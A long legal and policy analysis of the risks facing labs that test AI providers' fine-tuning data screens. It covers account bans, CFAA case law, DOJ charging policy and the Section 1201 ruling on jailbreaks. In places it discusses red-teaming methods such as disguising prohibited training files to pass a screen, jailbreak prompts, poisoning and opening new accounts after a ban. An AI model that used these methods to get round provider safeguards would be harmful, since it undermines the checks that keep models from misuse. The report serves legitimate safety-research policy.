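If the lab finishes its 200 files, it can report that the screen probably accepts no more than 1.5 per cent of files like these. If the provider bans it after 10 rejections, the most it can say is that the screen probably accepts no more than about a quarter. (Ten is an invented figure, since the real thresholds aren't public.)

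A screen that accepts one prohibited file in ten has a 35 per cent chance of rejecting the first ten, so a lab banned at that point could easily mistake it for a screen that accepts none. The chance that the same screen would reject 200 in a row is less than one in a billion.

The formula still holds for an unbroken run of rejections when the provider decides when the test stops. If the tenth rejection triggers the ban, the chance of reaching it without a single acceptance is still (1 − *p*)^10. If a few files had been accepted first, the percentage of files rejected would slightly overstate the true rejection rate, because the last file before the ban is always a rejection.

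The formula does depend on three assumptions, and a fine-tuning test could violate all of them:

- **The files are a random sample of the misuse the lab cares about.** If the lab sends its most blatant files first and then loses its account, it has learned only about blatant files. Shuffling the 200 beforehand fixes this.
- **Each result is independent of the others.** If the 200 files are light rewrites of 10 originals, the screen may treat each family alike, and the true bound could be nearer 26 per cent than 1.5. The results would also be linked if earlier rejections made the provider stricter with everything the account sent afterwards.
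- **The screen stays the same throughout.** If the provider updates it halfway, the lab has tested two screens with 100 files each, and the bound for each is 3 per cent.

A ban harms research on the check of finished models even more. Only files that pass the data check reach that stage, so a lab banned after ten straight rejections has no observations of it. The lab may also have sent too few harmless files to estimate how often they are wrongly rejected, which the forum complaints suggest is worth measuring.

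### What else a lab loses

Losing access may harm a researcher's other projects more than the study that triggered it. Longpre and colleagues point out that researchers need the same accounts for other work, and when OpenAI cuts off access over risky GPT-5 prompts, it does so for the whole organisation. If a university department shares one account, a doctoral student's test of the screening could interrupt a colleague's project on translating medical leaflets. A supervisor could sensibly refuse the test for that reason, even if they did not fear a lawsuit.

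A banned lab would also find it hard to regain access. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to newcomers, so the lab couldn't resume there under a new organisation even if the terms allowed it. OpenAI may check the business-registration or tax records of organisations that go through its verification process, and it can decline their applications. Returning after a ban can also raise questions under anti-hacking law.

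Without an account, the lab can't run an extra comparison that a journal reviewer asks for, or check whether the provider has fixed a weakness the lab reported. Other groups may also take the ban as a warning, because many wait to see what happens to the first group to test a service.

Banned users can also lose data. Anthropic lets them export their data but may restrict what they can export, depending on the violation. An OpenAI customer who posted *Help! Banned (API + everything) > OpenAI Recognized Their Error* described losing prepaid credit and more than two years of work. This is one person's account, and it says OpenAI had already acknowledged the mistake. Users may also lose access without breaking a rule. A reply in the forum thread *Banned for no reason, terrible support* refers to a "mass suspension event" on 5 July 2026, which OpenAI had reported as resolved. A lab that has sent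 200 prohibited files would find it much harder to argue that its ban was an error.

### Telling a tester from an attacker

A provider could avoid most of this harm if it could recognise researchers. Longpre and colleagues see recognising them as the main difficulty in protecting them from suspension, but think that vetting researchers beforehand or reviewing suspensions afterwards could solve it.

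The training data does little to help a provider tell a test from a real attack, because a good test file has to resemble a real attack. If a lab marked its files so that the provider could recognise them, the test would measure only how the screen treats marked files.

A provider can learn little from content alone if labs and attackers upload similar files. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 accounts upload plainly prohibited files in a month, and that 5 belong to labs and 995 to attackers. After reading the files, the provider would still put the odds that a given account belongs to a lab at 5 to 995. Suppose it also checks who owns each account, and finds that some show a sign of a genuine research group that is 50 times as common among labs as among attackers. The odds for an account with that sign rise to 250 to 995, which is only about a 20 per cent chance of belonging to a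 lab. A university email address is probably weaker evidence than that, since attackers can be students or can steal a student's login.

*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that an attacker's dataset may look entirely innocuous. A provider that judged intent by the data alone could therefore ban a lab, or a company building a violence filter, while missing a careful attacker.

The customer's later behaviour is more informative. A lab would typically run a fixed set of test prompts on the finished model and then delete it, whereas an attacker would put the model to use. But a provider that waits to see which happens has already trained a harmful model and let a stranger use it. The provider also has good reason to ban first and hear appeals later, because wrongly trusting an attacker could harm it far more than wrongly banning a lab, which would lose it one small customer and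 perhaps bring some bad publicity.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI now checks customers as well as content. It acknowledges that its automated monitors may affect legitimate security professionals, and it offers trusted users access for higher-risk work. These users must still follow the usage policies, so their access does not give them permission to test the safeguards.

Users can also lose approved status. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), an approved user of one of OpenAI's security models reported losing access because of a technical fault, which OpenAI confirmed. OpenAI asked the user to verify again, but the new check returned an ineligible result. Support staff said they could not restore the earlier approval or change the new result.

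## Whether testing could break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

If a provider bans a lab from its fine-tuning service and the lab keeps using it, the lab may be committing a crime as well as breaching a contract. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) forbids accessing computers without permission. Congress aimed it at people who break into computers, but prosecutors and companies have also used it against people who had a valid login and broke the owner's rules. A lab that uploads prohibited training files from a paid account is in much the same position.

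### The two offences

Two of the CFAA's offences could apply to a fine-tuning test. The first, under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, is intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or exceeding authorised access, and thereby obtaining information from a protected computer. A person exceeds authorised access when they are allowed to access a computer but use that access to obtain or alter information they are not entitled to obtain or alter. A protected computer is any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce, including one outside the US whose use affects American commerce, so a French company's servers could qualify.

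A lab that pays for the service and uploads prohibited files meets most of this definition. It accesses the provider's computers on purpose and obtains information from them, such as a rejection notice or a finished model's replies. The remaining element is authorisation, which the lab has at least until the provider withdraws it, because the provider gave the lab an account. Before then, the provider would have to argue that the lab *exceeded* its access by using it for something the terms forbid.

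A first offence of this kind normally carries up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for financial gain, furthered another crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as trespass), or obtained information worth more than $5,000. The law also punishes attempts, so if successfully submitting a prohibited file in the 200-file test were an offence, submitting one that was rejected might count as an attempt.

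The second offence, causing damage by transmission, is knowingly sending a program, information, code or command and, as a result, intentionally causing damage to a protected computer without authorisation. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. This offence doesn't depend on unauthorised access, so having a valid account is no defence in itself. The maximum sentence is ten years if the damage comes with a listed harm, such as losses of $5,000 within a year. A training file is clearly information that the lab transmits, so the dispute would be about whether the file damages anything, whether the lab intended the damage, and whether the provider had authorised it.

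### When a provider could sue

A provider can sue under the CFAA without a prosecutor's involvement if a violation caused it damage or loss. It can seek compensation and a court order, but must usually sue within two years. Unless the violation involved a more serious harm, such as physical injury, the provider must show losses of at least $5,000 in a year and can recover only economic damages.

The $5,000 loss threshold is easier to meet than it looks, because loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence and assessing the damage. Fenwick's *Accessing a Website After Receiving a Cease and Desist Letter*, a law firm's note on a suit by Facebook, reports that the court found sufficient loss because staff had spent many hours analysing, investigating and responding to the defendant's actions. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, five people investigating a suspicious account for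 ten hours each would cost a provider $5,000.

A provider that could claim only a few hundred dollars for breach of contract might therefore reach the CFAA's threshold through the cost of a thorough investigation. But that cost counts only if there was a violation, so the provider still has to prove that the lab's access was unauthorised or that its files caused damage.

### How courts have treated permission

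#### Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016)

Power Ventures ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. As part of a promotion, it caused messages to go out within Facebook to its users' friends. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter, but Power continued. In *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), usually called *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held Power liable for what it did after receiving the letter.

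The court said that violating a website's terms of use, "without more", cannot be the basis for liability under the CFAA. But someone who keeps accessing the site after the owner has explicitly revoked permission can be liable, and using "technological gamesmanship" or getting a third party to help with access does not excuse them.

A lab's first upload of a prohibited file would therefore not violate the CFAA merely because the terms forbid it. If the provider then tells the lab to stay off the service and the lab returns, the lab is in the same position as Power. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, where federal trial courts must follow the decision.

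#### Sandvig v. Barr (2020)

The lab's plan most resembles the one in *Sandvig v. Barr* (originally *Sandvig v. Sessions*), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Two computer scientists at Northeastern University, Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, wanted to find out whether hiring websites' ranking algorithms discriminated by race, gender or age. They planned to create fictitious job seekers, post fictitious jobs, and compare how the sites ranked the candidates. The sites' terms prohibited false information and fake accounts, so before starting, the researchers asked the court to rule that the First Amendment protected their work.

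The court decided that the plan was not a crime under the CFAA, so it didn't reach the constitutional question. It gave several reasons for refusing to let terms of service define an offence. Terms are long, change often and are largely unread, so they give poor notice of what conduct might be criminal. Treating a breach as a crime would also turn each website into "its own criminal jurisdiction". When a criminal statute remains ambiguous, courts apply the rule of lenity, which favours the narrower reading.

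The court looked for an "authentication gate" rather than relying on the terms of service. Such a gate is a check, such as a password, that makes users show they are the person entitled to the information. The researchers planned to log in with credentials they had created and to pay where a site charged, so they would not bypass a gate. A lab that opens its own account, pays for its training jobs and uploads its own files is in a similar position.

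*Sandvig* gives labs less protection than this similarity suggests. It is a trial court decision, so it doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned consumer websites, whereas a fine-tuning service sells to businesses and developers. The court did not decide whether a cease-and-desist letter revokes authorisation, because nobody had sent the researchers one. It also did not decide whether giving false or borrowed business details to get into private parts of a site would violate the Act, so a lab that faked business records to pass OpenAI's verification could not rely on the decision.

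#### Van Buren v. United States (2021)

In 2021 the Supreme Court settled a long disagreement among appeals courts about whether the Act covers people who misuse access they legitimately have. Nathan Van Buren, a police officer, was allowed to look up information in a police database only for police work, but he searched it for information to sell. The justices reversed his conviction by six votes to three. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, the court held that people exceed authorised access when they obtain information from areas of a computer that are off-limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases.

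Justice Barrett's opinion, as quoted by the technology policy blog Project DISCO, described the test as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or cannot enter a system, or a certain area within it. If the gate is up, entering for a bad reason isn't hacking.

This helps the lab a good deal, because a provider's complaint about 200 prohibited files would mostly concern the lab's purpose and what the files contain. The lab is allowed to use the upload page and the training service, and it receives results only in its own account. It hasn't accessed another customer's files or the provider's internal systems.

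But the court did not decide what can close a gate. On the legal website Lawfare, law professor Orin Kerr quoted a footnote that leaves open whether only technical limits count or contracts and policies do too. A provider could use this footnote to argue that its ban on safety testing closes the training service to testers. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* acknowledges uncertainty about terms of service and cease-and-desist letters, but expects courts to interpret the gate test narrowly. The provider's argument is also harder to make in the Ninth Circuit, where *Power Ventures* had already held that breaching terms of use doesn't by itself violate the Act.

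#### Amazon v. Perplexity (2026)

The newest of these cases involves AI, though not AI testing. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop for a user. Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store, and sued in November 2025 after Perplexity launched the assistant anyway. In March 2026 a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* describes that order as an extension of *Power Ventures* to AI agents.

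On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit set the order aside in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The court explained that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. It concluded that the user "accesses" Amazon's computers with the assistant as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed them. *Power Ventures* did not require a different answer, because the court there had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and spent most of its analysis on authorisation.

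That reasoning protects an intermediary but does little for a tester. A lab that fine-tunes a model from its own account is the user, even if a script or an AI agent uploads the 200 files. Amazon also objected only to Perplexity, and the shoppers still had permission to use their accounts. If a provider bans a lab and the lab keeps testing, the user itself is accessing the service without permission.

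The decision might help a group that writes testing software for others to run. If each lab ran the software on its own computers and sent files from its own account, the group could argue that it never accessed the provider's systems. That argument would be much weaker if the files went through the group's servers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, another law firm's summary, warns developers that direct communication between their servers and a website could still lead to liability.

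Testers can take some encouragement from the ruling, because the court applied the rule of lenity and worried that Amazon's reading of the Act could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity. But the case was at a preliminary stage, and the court limited its ruling to the facts before it. It also did not decide how to measure loss, though the trial judge had counted the hours Amazon's staff spent building tools to block Comet.

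Amazon can still enforce its terms of service, so a lab could defeat a CFAA claim and still be found in breach of contract. The law firm Ropes & Gray cites the case of hiQ, a company that collected public data from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit ruled in hiQ's favour on the CFAA in 2022, but a trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

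### Whether a data screen counts as a gate

A screen on training data is somewhat like a gate, because it is software that stops some of a customer's files from reaching the training machines. A provider could argue that a lab that gets a prohibited file past the screen has entered an area the screen was meant to close off.

But the screen checks the training file, not the customer's identity. The lab may use the training service before and after a rejection, and can submit an acceptable file a minute later. In *Van Buren*'s terms, the lab is inside the gate throughout, and the screen controls what it may do there. The screen also doesn't count as an access barrier under *Sandvig*'s test, because it doesn't authenticate anyone.

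What the lab gets from a successful upload supports this view. The CFAA's access offence is about obtaining information, and *Van Buren* gives files, folders and databases as examples of closed areas. A lab whose file passes the screen receives a newly trained model, not stored information that the provider was keeping from it.

Whether the lab disguised the file may matter too. As with a contractual ban on circumvention, the lab can point out that an undisguised file passed the provider's own check. This makes the upload look less like an intrusion, but it isn't a complete answer, because a security measure that is badly designed and lets intruders in is still a security measure. If the lab disguises the file, the provider can fairly say that the lab knew the check would otherwise have stopped it. The disguise is strong evidence of intent, but the provider would still have to persuade a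 court that the check was a gate controlling access.

Courts are much more likely to treat checks on who may have an account as gates, because a login page, an identity check and a block on a banned organisation all control who can get in.

### The argument that manipulating a model is hacking

Ido Kilovaty, a law professor at the University of Arkansas, takes a broader view of the statute. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, discusses prompt injection, by which he means writing a prompt that makes a model ignore its restrictions on content. His argument can be set out in four steps:

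1. *Van Buren* asks whether a technological gate keeps a person out of part of a system.
2. An AI system has code that separates permitted content from forbidden content.
3. A user who deliberately gets past that code has therefore gone through a closed gate.
4. The forbidden output is information obtained from the computer, even if the model generated it on the spot.

Kilovaty compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website's input field to read, change or delete restricted records. Courts and scholars accept SQL injection as hacking, and both techniques use carefully written input to make a system do what its code would normally prevent.

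The comparison with SQL injection is weakest on what the attacker obtains. SQL injection can expose existing records that the owner has restricted, such as other customers' addresses, while a prompt usually produces new text. If a chatbot writes instructions its developer wanted it to refuse, the user has caused a harmful output but hasn't necessarily opened a restricted part of the computer. Kilovaty replies that the law shouldn't distinguish between stored and newly generated information. That may be right about the word "information", but it doesn't show that the user was in a part of the computer closed to them.

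Kerr has argued that getting past code is a crime only if the code is a "real barrier" and not a "speed bump". Kilovaty also acknowledges that this distinction is hard to apply to AI, where ordinary users sometimes get past restrictions easily. He suggests that the law might have to give more weight to the user's intent and to how dangerous the output is. This would be a sensible way to choose which cases to prosecute, but it relies less on the gate that his argument starts with. In *Hacking Generative AI*, Kilovaty (2025) again argues that prompt injection violates the CFAA, this time as access in excess of authorisation, and proposes limiting prosecution to a small set of harmful and dangerous cases.

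Kilovaty's theory would apply most directly to a lab that used such prompts on its finished model. It could be extended to a lab that disguised training files, but it would be hard to apply to files that the lab submitted openly, because it depends on a user bypassing the restriction.

#### An analysis by type of attack

Other scholars think the answer varies with what the tester does. Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, considered eight kinds of attack on a paid machine-learning service, carried out by a legitimate user bound by terms based on Google's. They compared the narrow reading of unauthorised access, under which a user must get round a technical barrier, with the broad one, under which breaching a policy could be enough. They also considered the damage offence. Four of the eight bear on fine-tuning tests:

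| Attack | Unauthorised access, narrow reading | Unauthorised access, broad reading | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion (changing an input to get a desired response) | No | No | No |
| Model stealing (copying a model by querying it) | No | Possible | No |
| Reprogramming (making a system do a task it was not built for) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning (contaminating the data a system learns from) | No | Possible | Yes |

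The paper, published before *Van Buren*, correctly predicted that the Supreme Court would choose a narrower reading. Its column for the broad reading now matters less, but isn't quite obsolete because of the Court's footnote about contracts.

Evasion is the closest match for getting a prohibited file past a data screen, because the lab submits an input that it hopes the classifier will misclassify. In one of the paper's examples, researchers got a commercial antivirus program to classify malicious software as harmless. Siva Kumar and his co-authors saw little legal risk there, because the researchers tricked the system into a wrong answer without bypassing an access barrier. This conflicts with Kilovaty's view that deliberately defeating a content restriction is unauthorised access. However, the terms assumed in the paper had no clause on bypassing safeguards, so OpenAI's terms might have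 changed its conclusion under the broad reading.

In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney later examined different types of prompt injection under the same statute. It makes sense to consider different types of fine-tuning tests separately too, since a single study can include open uploads, disguised uploads and prompts to the finished model.

The narrower view seems more persuasive after *Van Buren*, particularly for files submitted openly, but it remains a prediction. None of the four cases above involved anyone testing an AI model, and the court in *Amazon v. Perplexity* found little or no case law even on responsibility for AI agents.

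### Whether a harmful model is damage

The table's rating for poisoning looks worrying for the lab, because harmful fine-tuning also puts bad data into training. Siva Kumar's group thought poisoning very likely causes damage under the CFAA. Their example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations with users. Within a day of its release in 2016, some users taught it to post racist comments, and Microsoft withdrew it.

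Tay was a single chatbot that Microsoft offered to everyone, so corrupting it spoiled it for Microsoft and other users. A fine-tuning customer gets a separate customised model. If a lab trains its copy of a Gemini model on 200 prohibited files, that copy becomes harmful, but the Gemini model that other customers use is unchanged, so the lab hasn't impaired a model that anyone else relies on.

A provider could answer that the customised model is still a program on its computers, and that removing safeguards impairs the program's integrity. The statute covers "any impairment" to a program, with no exception for a customer's own copy. The table's reprogramming row also gives the provider some support, since it lists making a system do an unintended task as damage.

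The lab has a good reply, because fine-tuning is supposed to change how the copy behaves and the provider sells the service for that purpose. The damage also has to be unauthorised and intentional, and a customer who pays to alter a model will usually believe that it has permission to do so. The provider might say that it authorised only harmless changes, but then the case again depends on the terms of service, and courts have resisted that kind of argument in access cases. Those rulings concern a different part of the CFAA, so a court might not extend them to damage. A court seems unlikely to call a private copy damaged merely because its owner trained it to write offensive text, but no ruling guarantees this.

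The lab would be at more risk if its test affected shared systems. Prosecutors have used the damage offence against people who overwhelm a system with traffic, so a lab should not submit so many jobs at once that it slows the service for other customers. Two hundred small jobs, run one after another, are unlikely to do this. A provider might also use uploaded files to retrain its screen. If a lab knew this and chose files to corrupt the screen, its conduct would look much more like poisoning. A lab that only wants to measure the screen has no reason to do that, and can say so in a written research plan.

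### The Justice Department's policy

Even where the statute is unclear, federal prosecutors are unlikely to charge a careful lab. Since May 2022, their manual has told them to decline a CFAA case if the evidence shows the defendant was conducting, and intended to conduct, good-faith security research. The U.S. Department of Justice presented this as the first such instruction in *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*. The department's website now marks that announcement as archived, but the policy was still in the manual in May 2026, with no revision listed since 2022.

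*9-48.000*, a section of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual, says researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability in good faith. They must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn primarily to promote the security or safety of that kind of machine or service, or of its users. A lab could meet the requirement to avoid harm by limiting who can use its harmful models and deleting them afterwards. The requirement on how findings are used would be harder to meet if the lab threatened to publish unless the provider paid, and the manual gives extortion as an example of bad faith.

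The manual mentions safety as a permitted use of the results, but it requires the testing itself to concern a security flaw or vulnerability. This creates a problem for testers. A screen that accepts prohibited files might count as a security flaw because it fails to stop misuse. But a lab might also study whether an accepted file makes a model more hateful or more willing to encourage self-harm, and a prosecutor could see this as a safety problem rather than a security one.

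*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report based on a July 2022 workshop, defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. A failed data screen fits that definition fairly well. But the report also describes deep uncertainty about what counts as a vulnerability in an AI system. It nevertheless recommends against amending anti-hacking laws for attacks on AI "at this time".

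In April 2024 the bug bounty company HackerOne asked the Justice Department for a charging policy that would protect independent red teaming and testing of AI trustworthiness (*Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA*, 2024). Later that year, in remarks that HackerOne quoted, senior department official Nicole Argentieri described independent research on the functioning and security of AI systems as essential. Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming* reported that her division was updating its guidance on vulnerability disclosure to cover AI. That guidance is separate from the charging policy, however, which in May 2026 still referred only to security research.

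#### Protection that doesn't depend on being a researcher

The manual's second set of limits may help a tester more, because they apply whether or not the testing counts as security research. Prosecutors may not charge someone with exceeding authorised access solely for breaking the terms of a web service available to the general public. They may not argue that a breach automatically withdrew the user's permission, even if the contract provides for that. They must also show that code or configuration divided the computer into areas, and that the defendant entered one that was entirely off-limits to them. A lab that stays within its own account would seem not to meet the conditions for this charge.

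These limits no longer protect a lab once the provider bans it. If the owner expressly revokes permission, for example in an unambiguous cease-and-desist letter that the recipient receives and understands, the department will treat later access as unauthorised. A banned lab could still argue that its research was in good faith, but it would have lost its simplest defence.

#### Who can ignore the policy

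The policy guides federal prosecutors but expressly gives defendants no rights they can enforce in court, and the department could change it without Congress. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that the policy does not affect civil suits or state laws against unauthorised access. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's alert *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022) also warns that security researchers may still face civil liability. An AI company could therefore sue a lab even if the department declined to charge it.

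California has its own computer-access law, which prosecutors and private parties can use. It defines access broadly enough to include causing a computer to process data, so it could easily cover a training job. But the lab would violate the law only if it lacked permission. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the state claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. The court was deciding who had accessed Amazon's computers, so the ruling doesn't show how California law would treat a tester. Section 1201 and foreign hacking laws raise separate questions.

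### Which acts carry the most risk

The ranking below assumes a US lab working from its own account, except where noted in the table. It covers only the CFAA and is inferred from cases about other kinds of service.

| Act | Risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Returning after an explicit ban, directly or through someone else | Highest | *Power Ventures* imposed liability for access after revocation |
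| Using false business records to pass an account check | High | The check controls who may enter, and *Sandvig* left the question open |
| Disguising prohibited files to get past the screen | Uncertain | The outcome depends on whether a content filter is a gate |
| Trying to get round the finished model's remaining restrictions | Uncertain, probably lower | Kilovaty's theory covers it, but the lab is using its own model |
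| Uploading prohibited files openly | Low | The lab breaks the terms but stays within its account |
| Uploading harmless comparison files | Very low | The lab is using the service normally |

Returning after a ban is legally riskier than uploading openly, and the difference is large enough to affect how a lab plans its study. A lab that uploads its files openly and records the screening results has a fairly strong argument that it never exceeded its access. If the provider closes the account after ten of 200 files, that argument doesn't cover returning to upload the other 190.

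A provider that tells a lab its account is closed and it may not return has almost certainly withdrawn permission to use the service. It is less clear that rejecting a file or issuing an account warning withdraws permission.

The case is harder if the provider lets the lab keep its account but sends a letter telling it to stop testing. The lab could argue that *Van Buren* protects it because the letter restricts only its purpose and its access remains open. But a specific written objection from the computer's owner is much stronger than a general clause in the terms. The argument might succeed, but a university would take a considerable risk by relying on it, and the provider could then close the account.

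Opening a new account after a ban is legally riskier than ignoring a letter telling the lab to stop, because the provider has usually also blocked the old account in software. The lab would then be bypassing a technical barrier against a specific customer. A court could find that unauthorised even if it thought the Act covers only the bypassing of technical barriers.

Asking another university to upload the remaining files for the banned lab carries some of the same risk, because *Power Ventures* held that enlisting a third party doesn't excuse liability. A second lab that independently decides to repeat the study from its own account is in a better position, because the provider hasn't withdrawn that lab's permission.

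## Copyright, fraud and illegal-content laws

A lab that complies with the CFAA can still break other laws. The 200-file test could violate copyright law if the provider's screen counts as a digital lock on its software, and fraud law if the lab lies to get its account. Some files are also illegal to possess regardless of purpose. Officials have given the copyright question the most attention, and the answer so far is fairly reassuring for testers.

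### What Section 1201 forbids

Section 1201 of US copyright law, which Congress passed in 1998 with digital piracy in mind, bans circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. DVD encryption is a typical example. Circumventing a measure means decrypting, bypassing, removing, deactivating, impairing or otherwise avoiding it without the copyright owner's authority. A measure effectively controls access if people ordinarily have to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to reach the work. A password prompt qualifies because the password is the information.

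Software can be a copyrighted work, so a provider might argue that its data screen is such a measure. The statute lets a copyright owner seek $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving any loss. If a court treated each of the lab's 200 files as a separate act, the total would be between $40,000 and $500,000, far more than the lab would probably owe for breach of contract. The criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations for commercial advantage or private financial gain, and they exempt nonprofit educational institutions.

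Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the ban, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Supporters of an exemption must show that the ban is more likely than not to hamper lawful uses over the next three years, according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024).

### The petition to exempt AI research

In the round that began in 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for permission to bypass access controls on generative AI models to study bias. HackerOne, OpenPolicy and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security research, asked the Office to cover other harmful outputs too. Several academics joined them, including Longpre, the lead author of the safe harbor paper. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), a memo on a meeting that it and the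 academics held with the Office, asks for an exemption "not limited to security or safety". The wider scope mattered because the existing exemption for good-faith security research might not cover a study of racist or sexual outputs.

The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Office about the value of such research. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, supported an exemption.

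The exemption's opponents were an app developers' association, a group of copyright owners, and the bodies behind DVD and Blu-ray copy protection, which worried that it might cover disc players containing AI. The opponents also argued, more convincingly, that the obstacle for researchers was contracts. Steven Englund, speaking for the copyright owners, told a hearing that the Copyright Office couldn't "immunize researchers from terms of service violations".

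The Register of Copyrights largely agreed. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she called the research valuable and probably noninfringing, but recommended refusing the petition. She concluded that the harms came from "third-party control of online platforms" rather than Section 1201, and that an exemption would leave that control in place. The Librarian of Congress adopted her recommendations in October 2024.

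### Why the Register thought the law did not apply

She considered each barrier that researchers had described, starting with accounts. A login system controls access, so hacking one could violate Section 1201. But a banned researcher who opens a new account logs in with valid credentials, and most trial courts that have considered the point have held that using valid credentials isn't circumvention, even without authorisation.

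The Register noted that she was not approving this conduct, only placing it outside Section 1201. It remains risky under the CFAA.

Rate limits, which cap how often a customer can send requests, also fell outside the definition, but for a different reason. They require the user to wait, not to apply any information. A researcher who spaces out requests is complying with the limit, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to do this.

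The Register then considered safeguards: filters on prompts and replies, hidden instructions that guide a model, and training that teaches it to refuse. None requires a user to supply anything like a key, and an almost unlimited variety of prompts gets through. A jailbreak prompt is worded to draw out something the model would normally refuse. In her view, such a prompt may defeat the purpose of a safeguard, but the system processes it like any other.

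The academics had also raised fine-tuning, citing a 2023 study in which it weakened models' safety training. The Register thought a Section 1201 claim over fine-tuning would face "several challenges". Safety training was unlikely to count as an effective access control, partly because the same study found that harmless fine-tuning could weaken it by accident.

She didn't discuss the screens that check uploaded training data, but most of her reasoning applies to them. A data screen requires no key and accepts any number of harmless files. A disguised file goes through the same check as every other file, much as a jailbreak prompt goes through the same check as other prompts. It is also unclear what copyrighted work the lab would gain access to by getting a file accepted. The Register doubted that users of hosted services ever access the underlying model, and nobody had settled whether models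 are copyrightable.

The CFAA has different wording, though, so a court could accept the Register's reasoning about disguised files and still find a CFAA violation.

### The missing evidence of deterrence

The petition's supporters also claimed that fear of Section 1201 discouraged research. The Register wanted an example of a project that someone had dropped or narrowed because of the law, but the supporters had none.

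One study the supporters cited had left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of its main experiment. The researchers said this was partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attacks, and they didn't mention Section 1201. The supporters also cited Southen's dispute with Midjourney. Southen had opened two more accounts after his bans and finished the project, and the Register found no sign that Midjourney had threatened a Section 1201 claim. The Register counted the 2023 fine-tuning study, which ran partly on OpenAI's platform, among several projects that had gone ahead without apparent trouble.

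The Register's demand for examples was reasonable under the rulemaking's standard of proof, but examples of deterred research are hard to collect. Abandoned projects produce no papers, and a researcher who fears a lawsuit has little reason to describe the plan to a government office. NTIA accepted the academics' general statements about deterrence. It agreed with the Register that Section 1201 did not cover new accounts and rate limits, but thought the section would cover a jailbreak prompt that exposed a model's hidden instructions.

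As a fallback, NTIA suggested reading the existing security research exemption as covering some AI research. The Register declined, in part because that exemption requires a lawfully acquired device or the system owner's authorisation, and an uninvited test on a provider's servers has neither. She also had reservations about ever exempting work on servers that researchers have no legal right to use, since other people would pay the running costs.

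The Register also worried that granting the exemption would imply that similar research outside its scope was illegal, when it probably wasn't.

### Why supporters called it a partial win

The Hacking Policy Council had asked the Copyright Office to confirm that common testing techniques don't violate Section 1201, and the Office did so in some detail in its refusal. A post by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy called the reasoning "actually good news". If a company threatens a tester with a Section 1201 suit over a jailbreak prompt or a new account, the tester can now quote the Copyright Office in reply. In *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, HackerOne's chief legal officer, Cohen, also credited the ruling with lowering legal risk.

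But the Office's reasoning is not an exemption, and it covers only the techniques the Register examined. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that Section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption for AI research that isn't about security. A lab that decrypted a protected copy of a model's weights to study the model's biases would get little help from the ruling.

Courts also don't have to follow the Register, who described parts of the record as thin. In 2024 she saw no sign that the owners of hosted AI services had used Section 1201 to deter this kind of research. Google has since sued SerpApi, a company that scrapes its search results, under that section. A judge dismissed the suit in July 2026 but left Google free to refile, according to *dmca 1201*, Techdirt's page of posts on the subject. Scraping search results is very different from testing a data screen, but the suit shows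 that a company that sells fine-tuning is willing to sue under Section 1201.

### The current rulemaking

Petitions for the next round were due on 24 August 2026, and on 28 October the Office announced that the Register intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair, which had drawn serious opposition. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* includes the security research exemption, and Blaze and Bellovin were among those who asked to keep it, in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*. The exemption will therefore very probably last until October 2030 and still require a lawfully acquired device or the owner's permission.

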